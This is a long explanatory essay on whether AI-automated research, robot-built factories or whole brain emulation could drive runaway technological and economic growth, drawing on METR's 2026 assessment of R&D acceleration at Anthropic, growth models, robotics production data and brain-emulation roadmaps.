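But it depends on which experiments matter. Some techniques work on small models and fail on large ones, so before a company commits all its chips to a new method for three months, it will want to test the method at a reasonable fraction of full scale. If each test takes a hundredth of the chips for three months, more efficient software won't increase the number of tests the company can run in a year on fixed hardware. The dispute over compute bottlenecks is largely about whether researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed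 size or need experiments that grow with the models. Fixed hardware is a minor problem if small experiments are enough. Otherwise, a software explosion would need more chips or very good guesses about which methods will work at scale.

Some research tasks may also take longer to automate than others. Eth and Davidson concede that current systems struggle with longer and less well-defined work. If AI made 90% of the work at a company instantaneous and people still did the remaining 10% at their usual speed, the company would be only ten times faster. Better AI would not speed it up further until someone automated part of the remaining work. The accelerating loop therefore depends on automating the last few tasks too, which are presumably difficult.

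### What METR found at Anthropic

Until recently, nearly all the evidence about the loop came from historical estimates like these or from AI companies' descriptions of themselves. In the autumn of 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, took a closer look at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure whether Anthropic is improving its models faster than it used to, and how much of any speed-up is due to AI.

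The work ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR's team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Anthropic provided scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, surveys, counts of code, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff, according to METR's list, quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR did not try out the unreleased models itself and, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), had not asked to.

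METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR fitted a trend to the scores of successive models and found that it was about 1.9 times as steep after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made roughly two years of progress, at its old pace, in one year.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the METR data behind this result included three recent unreleased models, known only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 in the technical documentation for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its own figure is higher because it includes the unreleased models. With only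 the public models, the data could show a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. According to Brinsa, the unreleased models made a lasting change of pace look more plausible.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that progress had barely sped up. Drawing on the confidential evidence as well, METR judges overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. Most, but not all, of the team shared this view.

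METR gives reasons it might be wrong in either direction. AECI consists of tasks with checkable answers, and models may be improving more slowly at work that is harder to grade. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like acceleration. In the other direction, further automation may already be speeding up progress more than the trend line shows.

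The cause is less certain than the speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. EconoTimes reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but has no decisive evidence for this figure, and that Anthropic's staff disagreed. METR also thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, according to Brinsa. On the simplest reading of the 80%, a company that had doubled its pace would still be going about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI.

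Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR says the redactions removed more than half of the evidence it found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that an exact account of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks. His argument is reasonable, but it leaves the public relying on the judgement of a small team whose members partly disagreed.

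There is some reason to prefer that judgement to the company's. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR also read the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" what was happening.

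The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to support much of a conclusion. It matters mainly because Anthropic's safety rules set a threshold for dramatic acceleration of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading the assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed.

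### From faster researchers to faster research

Measures of individual productivity give much larger numbers. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October 2026. According to The Indian Express, this was double what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. METR gave the polls little weight because people answered them quickly and without much thought.

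METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of surveys in its review of the company's February risk report. It objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low at the time, but based its judgement on other evidence. It also complained that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. In the autumn, METR found that this was happening.

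Counts of code are less subjective. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day into its shared programs in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing for himself and not for METR, asked what this implies for a researcher's total output. In one standard economic model, output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If coding is a third of the work, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or twice the output, and if it is half, about 2.8 times. Kwa tried several models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone more than double output.

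Kwa's argument assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it was before 2025, which is doubtful. AI systems can write a long program where a person would have written a short one, and people will run more experiments of marginal value when the code for them takes almost no effort to write. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second human did.

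Anthropic also publishes an automation index, which tracks the share of its AI research that Claude "leads". In September 2026 the company put this share at 26% for August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and Claude still works under human supervision when it leads. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extends the trend to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. This assumes that the remaining tasks will be as easy to automate as the ones AI has already taken over.

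For a given change in the company's pace, the higher these productivity figures are, the weaker the case for an explosion. Suppose half of Anthropic's old progress came from growing computing power. The growth of training compute did not speed up, so the other half, software progress, must have tripled for the overall pace to double. If researchers really became 12 times as productive, the formula with the exponent $a$ for thinking gives $12^a = 3$, so $a$ is about 0.44. If they became only four times as productive, $a$ is about 0.79. With $R$ at 2, as before, *r* is 0.88 in the first case and 1.58 in the second.

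This calculation can't give us an estimate, because its inputs are invented and it leaves out hiring and everything else that changed. It does show two possible explanations for the gap between the staff's 12 and METR's 2. One is that the staff exaggerate, in which case AI has helped researchers less so far, but the loop may be strong. The other is that something besides their own work, most likely the supply of experiments, is limiting the company's progress. If experiments are the constraint, AI has already helped researchers a great deal, and the loop may be weak.

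METR looked for such constraints and saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. The finding also concerns a company that keeps buying chips. METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, but compute was still growing. A software-only explosion depends on what happens to AI research when the supply of chips stays fixed, and nobody has observed that yet.

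No one has seen the loop run without people, either. METR's sources told it that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, and that AI systems had not independently carried out any major, high-impact part of training a model. METR did see signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is making strong progress. At Anthropic, people still choose the direction of the work and do the tasks that AI can't.

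A doubled pace during this period is consistent with both outcomes. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up whether *r* is 0.7 or 1.2, because each newly automated task frees people for the others. The two cases diverge only once automation is complete and no people are left to free. METR's result is therefore better evidence of how far automation has gone than of whether AI research will keep speeding itself up.

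The reported doubling surprised some well-informed people. By thezvi's account, the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR was doubtful because returns diminish and progress depends heavily on growing compute, so the other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to double a company's pace. If the doubling is real, either those inputs did grow that fast or the returns are better than METR thought. Either explanation makes full automation look closer, but only better returns would make it more likely that progress keeps accelerating afterwards.

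More years of AECI scores won't separate these explanations while Anthropic keeps adding chips and automating tasks at the same time. A more useful test would be to hold the computing power for one line of research constant, let successive models work on it, and see whether each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. A company could do this now with a small part of its hardware, but it would still have to find out whether the results held for full-sized models and be willing to publish them.

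## Could robots and automated factories drive runaway growth?

AI research may slow down if the stock of chips is fixed, but companies design better chips and build more chip factories every year. If machines could do all the work behind those factories, from mining the ore to installing the equipment, the supply of human workers would no longer limit the output of chips, steel, power stations or robots. Such an economy could grow by building copies of its own machines and factories, which writers on the subject call an industrial explosion.

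### Two loops through hardware

Forethought distinguishes two ways in which AI could increase its own supply of computing power. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over the research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. Better chips can run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which then design even better chips. The loop needs no new factories, but refitting existing ones and printing a useful stock of new chips takes many months.

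In the chip-production loop, robots mine and transport the raw materials, build the factories and run them. The extra chips go to AI systems that design better robots, which build more factories.

The table compares both with the software loop. "Room to grow" is how far each loop could raise effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency.

| Loop | Main delay | Odds that it accelerates by itself | Room to grow |
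|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: months | about 50% | about 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Refitting factories and printing chips: many months | about 65% | about 6 |
| Chip production | Building factories: years | about 80% | about 5, or 14 with all the sun's energy |

Forethought calls these numbers very rough. It assumes that AI has already automated all the work in the loop, and it leaves out regulation and conflict. It gives software and chip technology together a 75% chance of accelerating, and all three loops together 90%.

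The odds for chip technology rest on a strong historical record. Each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Some of those inputs were laboratories and equipment, which automated thinking doesn't replace. But if the returns to thinking and experiments together are 5, thinking alone needs to supply only a little over a fifth of that to push *r* above 1. The software loop has a much smaller margin. The main worry is that returns will fall as chips approach physical limits. Forethought expects only about two of the six orders of magnitude to come from today's kind of chip. The rest would require getting close to Landauer's limit, the least energy an ordinary computer can use to erase one bit.

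### Why the slowest loop looks surest

Copying a factory takes no new ideas, so a second identical factory is no harder to build than the first, even though each new discovery may be harder than the last. If 1,000 robots can build 500 robots a year, 2,000 can build 1,000. Doubling the input doubles the output, so *r* starts at 1 without any improvements, and it rises above 1 if the robots also make robots even slightly better. Scarce materials could lower *r* again if each ton took more work to obtain. Forethought answers that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

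Suppose there are 100,000 general-purpose robots, and the stock doubles every year after replacing those that wear out. Reaching a billion means multiplying by 10,000, or 13.3 doublings, so it takes about 13 years. Now suppose the robots keep improving, so that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total becomes

$$\frac{1 - 0.9^{13.3}}{1 - 0.9} \approx 7.5 \text{ years}$$

This corresponds to an *r* of only about 1.15. As with software, most of the difference comes late. The first four doublings take four years in one case and almost three and a half in the other, but in the faster case the thirteenth doubling takes three to four months.

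However, Forethought's 80% applies only after robots have taken over every job in the supply chain. Those jobs are the most varied set of tasks in any of the loops, and Forethought expects AI to automate them last. If, to use invented numbers, the chance of full automation by some date were 30% for chip production and 70% for software, the chance of an accelerating loop by that date would be 24% for chips and 35% for software. The loop most likely to accelerate once automated can therefore still be less likely to accelerate by a given date.

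### When capital replaces labour

Economists have reached similar conclusions by a different method. Their models usually combine capital (machines, buildings and computers) with labour, and the result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) explains that when the elasticity is below 1, accumulating capital can't sustain growth by itself, because workers become the bottleneck. When it is above 1, accumulating capital is enough to sustain growth, even without technological progress.

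A small example shows how much this matters. Let capital $K$ and labour $L$ have equal weight:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \text{elasticity} = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

In this example, an economy starts with one unit each of capital and labour, and labour stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, a hundred times as much capital raises output by a factor of 1.98, and no amount of capital will more than double it. If the elasticity is 2, the same increase in capital raises output 30-fold. As capital keeps growing, output becomes roughly proportional to it, so an economy that reinvests a constant share of its output can keep growing exponentially with no extra workers.

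To get faster than exponential growth, productivity has to rise too. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which accumulating data lets machines take over more tasks. Its intuition is simple. Let output be productivity times capital, $Y = AK$, and let productivity rise with output, so that $A = Y^{\omega}$ with $\omega$ between 0 and 1. Rearranging gives

$$Y = K^{\frac{1}{1-\omega}}$$

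The exponent is above 1 and plays the same role as *r*. For example, if $\omega$ is 0.13, doubling output raises productivity by only about 9%, but each doubling of capital still takes about 10% less time than the last, as in the robot example.

Economists disagree more about which of these mechanisms matters most than about the mechanisms themselves. Trammell and Korinek, who study the economics of advanced AI, find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth in a wide range of models, even without automated research. Automating research would speed up the change but might not produce it alone. The AI researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett likewise argue that broad automation of ordinary work matters more than automated research. This is plausible because a better engine adds nothing to output until somebody builds it. But broad automation requires robots that can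 do that work, and automated researchers may be the ones to invent them.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs in economic data that this kind of growth had already begun. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post on an earlier version of the paper, describes one of his simulations, in which labour is constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Capital slowly takes a larger share of income and growth accelerates, although the rate of innovation never changes.

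Nordhaus derived six tests from this account. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, they include whether capital substitutes easily for labour and whether four measures are rising: productivity growth, capital relative to output, capital's share of income, and the share of computers and software within capital.

*Failed Singularity Model* reports that Nordhaus's best estimates on four of the six tests had the opposite sign from the one the model predicts. The online summary *Are we approaching the singularity?* notes, for example, that productivity growth was slowing. Nordhaus concluded that economic growth of 20% a year was at least a century away, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

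These results are good evidence that computers had not set off runaway growth by the time Nordhaus wrote, but weaker evidence about the future, because the data come from an economy in which machines could do only some of the work. In *Data-Driven Automation*, capital comes to dominate as machines take over more tasks, even if capital and labour complement each other at any fixed level of automation. Such an economy could fail Nordhaus's first test until automation was well advanced. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also cites a 2025 growth model by Erdil and colleagues in which world output could grow by more than 30% a year in 2045. This forecast is far from Nordhaus's largely because he extrapolated from past data, while Erdil's group modelled automation directly.

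The tests may be more useful as a warning, which is why the Stanford lab tracks a set of indicators over time, but it cautions that even positive readings would not prove that explosive growth was coming. The recent productivity data are already disputed. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that US productivity took off in 2025 as firms finally began to benefit from years of investment in AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* disagrees. It notes that in the boom of the late 1990s, output growth rose from its usual 3% a year to about 5%. After the 2009 financial crisis, measured productivity rose because hours of work fell faster than output, and CSIS thinks the recent figures look more like those from that period. An industrial explosion would have to produce a surge in output,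 so on this reading it has not started.

### How fast could an economy copy itself?

The most detailed estimate comes from Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. His *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) assumes that AI can do all the work people do and that technology does not otherwise improve. Binder argues that it makes little sense to build many more factories today because there would be nobody to staff them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. An economy that could manufacture its own workers could put far more of its output into expansion.

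Binder uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. A simple example is an economy that produces only machines. Each year, the machines produce output equal to their own value. Materials and energy use up 20% of this output, and replacing worn-out machines takes another 10%. The remaining 70% goes into new machines, so the stock grows at a continuous rate of 0.7 a year and doubles in about a year. Binder does the same calculation for about 400 industries to find the mix that can expand fastest.

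Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour. The economy would take far longer than that to double because the robot also needs a factory to work in, machine tools, steel and electricity, which require much more capital than the robot itself.

*The AI industrial explosion part 1*, the first post in Binder's series, adds worse ore and construction delays to the model. The doubling time is then 1.2 years if factories run at the emergency level that US Census surveys measure, or nine months if every plant runs every hour of the week. Allowing for a plausible amount of consumption raises these figures to 2.2 and 1.2 years.

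Those speeds apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, but today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder expects total output to take several years to double from this starting point. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then double again in another two.

The method has a respectable record. Its inventor, Wassily Leontief, projected in 1945 how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. But his forecast covered only five years of a familiar economy. Using the same kind of table for several doublings assumes that doubling every input still doubles the output, which gets harder to defend as the economy outgrows the one the tables describe. One reader who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that the analysis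 shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems fair, since Binder calculates what would follow from full automation, not how likely full automation is.

### What could hold it back?

Energy limits growth but probably wouldn't stop it. Binder estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times today's size would largely exhaust the world's oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would lengthen the economy's doubling time to nearly two years. The robots use about a kilowatt each, so a billion would draw about a terawatt, somewhat less than a third of the electricity the world now generates.

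Metals run short more gradually. The ore that copper miners work has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Binder's series estimates that in an economy ten times the present size, it would be down to about 0.15%, and mining a ton of copper would take about 3.3 times as much capital. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and freeing them takes at least a hundred times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses and is far more plentiful. Because mining is only about 1% of output, even large increases in its cost slow overall growth very little. But the case for abundant resources is much better for the first few doublings of the economy than for the rest. Growing tenfold takes only 3.3 doublings, while Forethought's five orders of magnitude for chip production would take nearly 17.

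Readers of Binder's series worried more about advanced chips. One thought that doubling cutting-edge production every year would be hard, and that chips might become the bottleneck by the fourth doubling, if not the first. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital required. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since an input that is 1% of a factory's costs can still stop the factory if nobody can supply it. His model also has just two delays, one for construction and one for everything else, so it can't show what happens when a single complicated machine takes far longer than the average. He accepts that growth would suffer for a while if AI workers needed a thousand times as much computing power as he assumes.

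People may keep doing some tasks because machines can't do them or because people don't want machines to do them. Binder argues that this matters less than it seems. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move over to it, and output could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. At one doubling a year, engineers would have a little over four years to automate the last task. The argument works less well if the task requires a skill that only a few hundred specialists have, such as repairing chip-making machines, than if most people could learn it.

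Regulation could stop growth that is technically possible. Binder doubts that it would for long, because any country that allowed the robots would become vastly richer: "Someone would say yes." The argument is more convincing once the technology has spread. Early on, a few governments could delay everyone else if they agreed to, because the supply chain for advanced chips runs through the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

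Another reader asked, if the economy doubles every month, "who is buying a car every other day?" Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so ordinary demand could support three or four doublings. After that, growth would have to come from new kinds of goods or from people who want production for its own sake. Other commenters suggested arms races as a further source of demand, since they have no natural limit. Rivalry between states may therefore be the best reason to expect growth to continue well beyond what people need to live comfortably.

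### Where robotics stands in 2026

All these calculations assume robots that can do most manual work, which nobody makes yet. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots manufacturers produced in 2025 and how fast output had grown since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
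| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |

Denain and Rivière advise against reading the figure for humanoids as the start of an explosion. The growth starts from a tiny base, and most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work. Customers buy them mainly for research or marketing. Four-legged robots are used commercially for inspection and security. Robotic arms have done productive work in factories for decades, and production of these arms is growing the slowest.

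Customers' willingness to pay for a robot is a more independent test than its maker's video. Binder mentions systems that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and Denain and Rivière mention high-precision work by the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Neither article reports how often the robots fail or need a person to step in. A robot that needs help every ten minutes still needs a worker nearby, so we would learn more about the physical loop from the number of useful hours between interventions than from the number of robots sold.

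Binder argues that robot hardware can already do skilled work and only needs better control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. An AI able to do every remote job would presumably be competent to control such machines. His examples support this argument for some tasks. But, as he says, remote control was worth the trouble only where a person couldn't be present, so the examples don't show that a machine can match a worker's speed and cost at an ordinary job.

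Humanoid robot prices are falling toward the level assumed in the case for runaway growth. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-size Optimus for $20,000. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* puts the current cost of humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, because companies make them in small numbers with a lot of custom engineering.

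If robots suddenly became useful, manufacturers would still need time to expand production. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Even if every suitable reducer went into humanoids, current world output would be enough for only about 500,000 a year. Denain and Rivière assume demand surges at the end of 2027, and conclude that manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

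Going from 16,000 robots a year to 5 million in five years would mean doubling about every seven months, faster than Binder's whole economy, even with people still running the factories. A small industry can grow this quickly because it draws steel, motors and power from a much larger economy, but it would have to make all of these itself once it became most of the economy. Rapid growth in robot sales over the next few years would therefore be weak evidence of how fast the full loop could run.

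Robots assembling robots would not help much at first either. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 people to build them and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run them. Replacing such a small workforce would save some money, but the large gains come only when robots can also expand the mines, gear factories and power stations that supply the assembly line.

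### Molecular manufacturing

Some writers expect doubling times much shorter than a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a fruit fly population can double in days, and suggests that industry might do the same if people learned to build robots that copy themselves as quickly. But fruit flies eat food that other organisms have already made, while a robot economy has to start with rock. Single-celled algae are a better comparison because they can double in about a day on little more than water, air, minerals and sunlight, though they make only more algae. Forethought concedes that general-purpose computer chips may take longer to produce than fly brains.

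Molecular manufacturing is the extreme form of this idea. In the 1980s, the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed molecule-sized machines that would position reactive molecules one at a time and could build a huge range of products, including copies of themselves. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* treats atomically precise manufacturing as the third phase of an industrial explosion. In the first phase, AI directs human workers, and in the second, robots build copies of themselves.

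Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, thought Drexler's assemblers were impossible. He argued that a machine would need many fingers to control the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that the ribosome, the structure that builds proteins in living cells, already assembles molecules to a plan. Smalley answered that ribosomes work in water, where nobody can make steel or silicon chips. Their published exchange ended in 2003 without agreement. The ribosome shows that molecular assembly is possible for some materials, but Drexler's assemblers would have to handle many more, and nobody has built a general assembler. An industrial explosion doesn't depend on one, because ordinary factories can also make the parts for more factories.

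### Would this be a singularity without superhuman minds?

Whether Binder's basic model produces runaway growth is debatable. With technology frozen, *r* is 1, so growth becomes much faster but doesn't keep accelerating. This would still fit the Stanford lab's description of an economic singularity, a regime of rapid growth driven by automation, and people might well fail to keep up with a world that was rebuilt every year or two. It would count as self-accelerating technology only if robots also improved their own design or production. Either way, it would not be an intelligence explosion.

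It might still lead to one. Binder expects his assumption of frozen technology to fail within a few doublings, when AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones. Forethought also describes a gradual scenario in which better software and chip designs aren't enough to keep AI progress accelerating, so robots have to expand the whole industrial base. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, limited by the years it takes to build factories, and speeds up until effective compute doubles in a few months or less. In that scenario, AI becomes far more capable than people only after a long industrial expansion, which would have to start with competent but unremarkable robots.

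## Could human brains be copied into computers?

The software and robot routes both require someone to work out how to build AI that can do everything people do. Whole brain emulation would avoid this problem by copying a brain that already works. The people making the copy would need to know how each part of the brain affects its neighbours, but not why the parts together produce thought.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) turned the idea into a research plan. In their terms, a simulation only has to match a system's outward behaviour, while an emulation also reproduces the internal processes that cause it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if you asked it about a childhood event that the diary leaves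 out, it would probably make something up. A true emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

### Scanning, modelling and running

The usual proposed scanning method would destroy the brain. Researchers would preserve the tissue with chemicals or by freezing it, cut it into slices tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick, and image every slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are 50 nanometres across or less, so the images would have to show details of about 5 nanometres.

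Software then lines up the images and follows each neuron from slice to slice. It also finds the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. It makes mistakes, so people have to proofread its work. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections.

To turn the map into a model, researchers need an equation for how each neuron responds to its inputs. A common simple choice is

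$$\tau \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\, s_j(t)$$

Here $V_i$ is the voltage of neuron $i$ above its resting level, $\tau$ sets how quickly that voltage leaks away, $s_j$ is the signal from neuron $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection, which is negative if $j$ inhibits $i$. When $V_i$ reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a brief pulse, called a spike, and its voltage resets. The connectome shows which $w_{ij}$ are not zero, and the number of synapses roughly indicates their size, but the other numbers, such as $\tau$ and the threshold, have to come from other sources.

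Finally, a computer runs the model by updating every neuron and synapse, perhaps a thousand times per simulated second. The model also needs a virtual or robotic body to send it sensations and carry out its movements. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that people deprived of sensation or movement develop mental deficits within days, and an emulated person presumably would too.

### How much detail is enough?

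Emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that at some level of detail, simple rules can stand in for everything smaller. Computers have this property, since you can predict what a program will do from its ones and zeros without tracking the exact currents in the chip. Emulation won't work if brains lack it, as turbulent fluids do.

The roadmap estimates what it would take to run one human brain in real time at various levels of detail. The years are when $1 million would buy enough processing power. The earlier year is based on the price trend for supercomputers, and the later one is based on the slower trend for ordinary computers.

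| What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 | 2008–2023 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019–2042 |
| Voltages and ion channels along each neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033–2068 |
| The above, plus the chemicals of metabolism | 10^6 | 10^25 | 2044–2087 |
| The above, plus proteins and their states | 10^8 | 10^27 | 2052–2100 |
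| Every molecule | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 2111–2201 |

Most experts at the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to the roadmap expected the answer to lie between the second and fourth rows. That range covers a factor of 10 million in processing power, or 25 years of progress even on the faster trend. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if the third row is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century.

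### What a static scan leaves out

Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells very well but reveal little about which chemicals a synapse releases, which receptors pick them up, or which ion channels (pores that let charged particles through) a neuron has. These features determine how strongly and how quickly a neuron responds. Microscopists also often miss gap junctions, which connect neurons electrically.

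Neuromodulators are another difficulty. These chemicals change how neurons behave, affecting mood and learning, and some drift well beyond the synapse that released them. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation would very likely need to include neuromodulators that were still undiscovered. They thought it might also need glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which would raise the storage demands at least tenfold.

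Better scans could supply some of this. In expansion microscopy, researchers make the tissue swell until a light microscope can distinguish its synapses, and they can label particular molecules at the same time. But no still image shows how a synapse changes with use. Researchers have to learn the rules for these changes from living tissue, and a copy that lacked those rules might remember its past but be unable to learn anything new.

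A scan also misses the brain's activity at the moment of preservation. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the copy to lack only the most recent memories as a result. People have recovered from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity had stopped, and they were still themselves.

### The worm, the fly and the mouse

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 300 neurons, and researchers published its connectome in 1986, after 15 years of work on slices from several animals. Four decades later, nobody has completely emulated the worm, partly because its wiring is a poor guide to its neural activity. Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from the connectome's predictions because some travelled outside the synapses.

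Zanichelli and colleagues treat BAAIWorm, a 2024 simulation of the worm, as a significant advance. It models 136 of the worm's 300 neurons. Its builders took the neurons' shapes and wiring from data, and checked five model neurons against electrical recordings from real ones. They assigned parameters to the others according to their function, then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The virtual worm zigzags toward an attractive chemical, as a real worm does. But after so much adjustment, a good match on one behaviour doesn't show that the model produces it in the same way as the worm. No simulation of the worm yet includes its neuropeptides, signalling molecules of which it has more than 300.

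The results for the fruit fly are more encouraging. In 2024, the FlyWire project published the connectome of a whole adult brain, with about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Proofreading it took 33 person-years. Shiu and colleagues used this map to model over 127,400 of the neurons with a version of the equation above. They took the wiring and synapse counts from the scan, used earlier predictions of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and took the electrical constants from previous studies. They assumed that neurons never fire spontaneously, and left out gap junctions and most effects of neuromodulators.

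Shiu's team fitted only one number, the strength of each synapse, which was the same throughout the brain. They set it so that a strong taste of sugar produced about 80% of the maximum response in a neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. Of the model's 164 experimental predictions about feeding and grooming, 91% were correct. A model with only one adjustable number was unlikely to fit those results by accident, so this is good evidence that wiring determines much of how a fly responds to taste and touch. It is much weaker evidence about learning or long-term memory, which the tests didn't cover.

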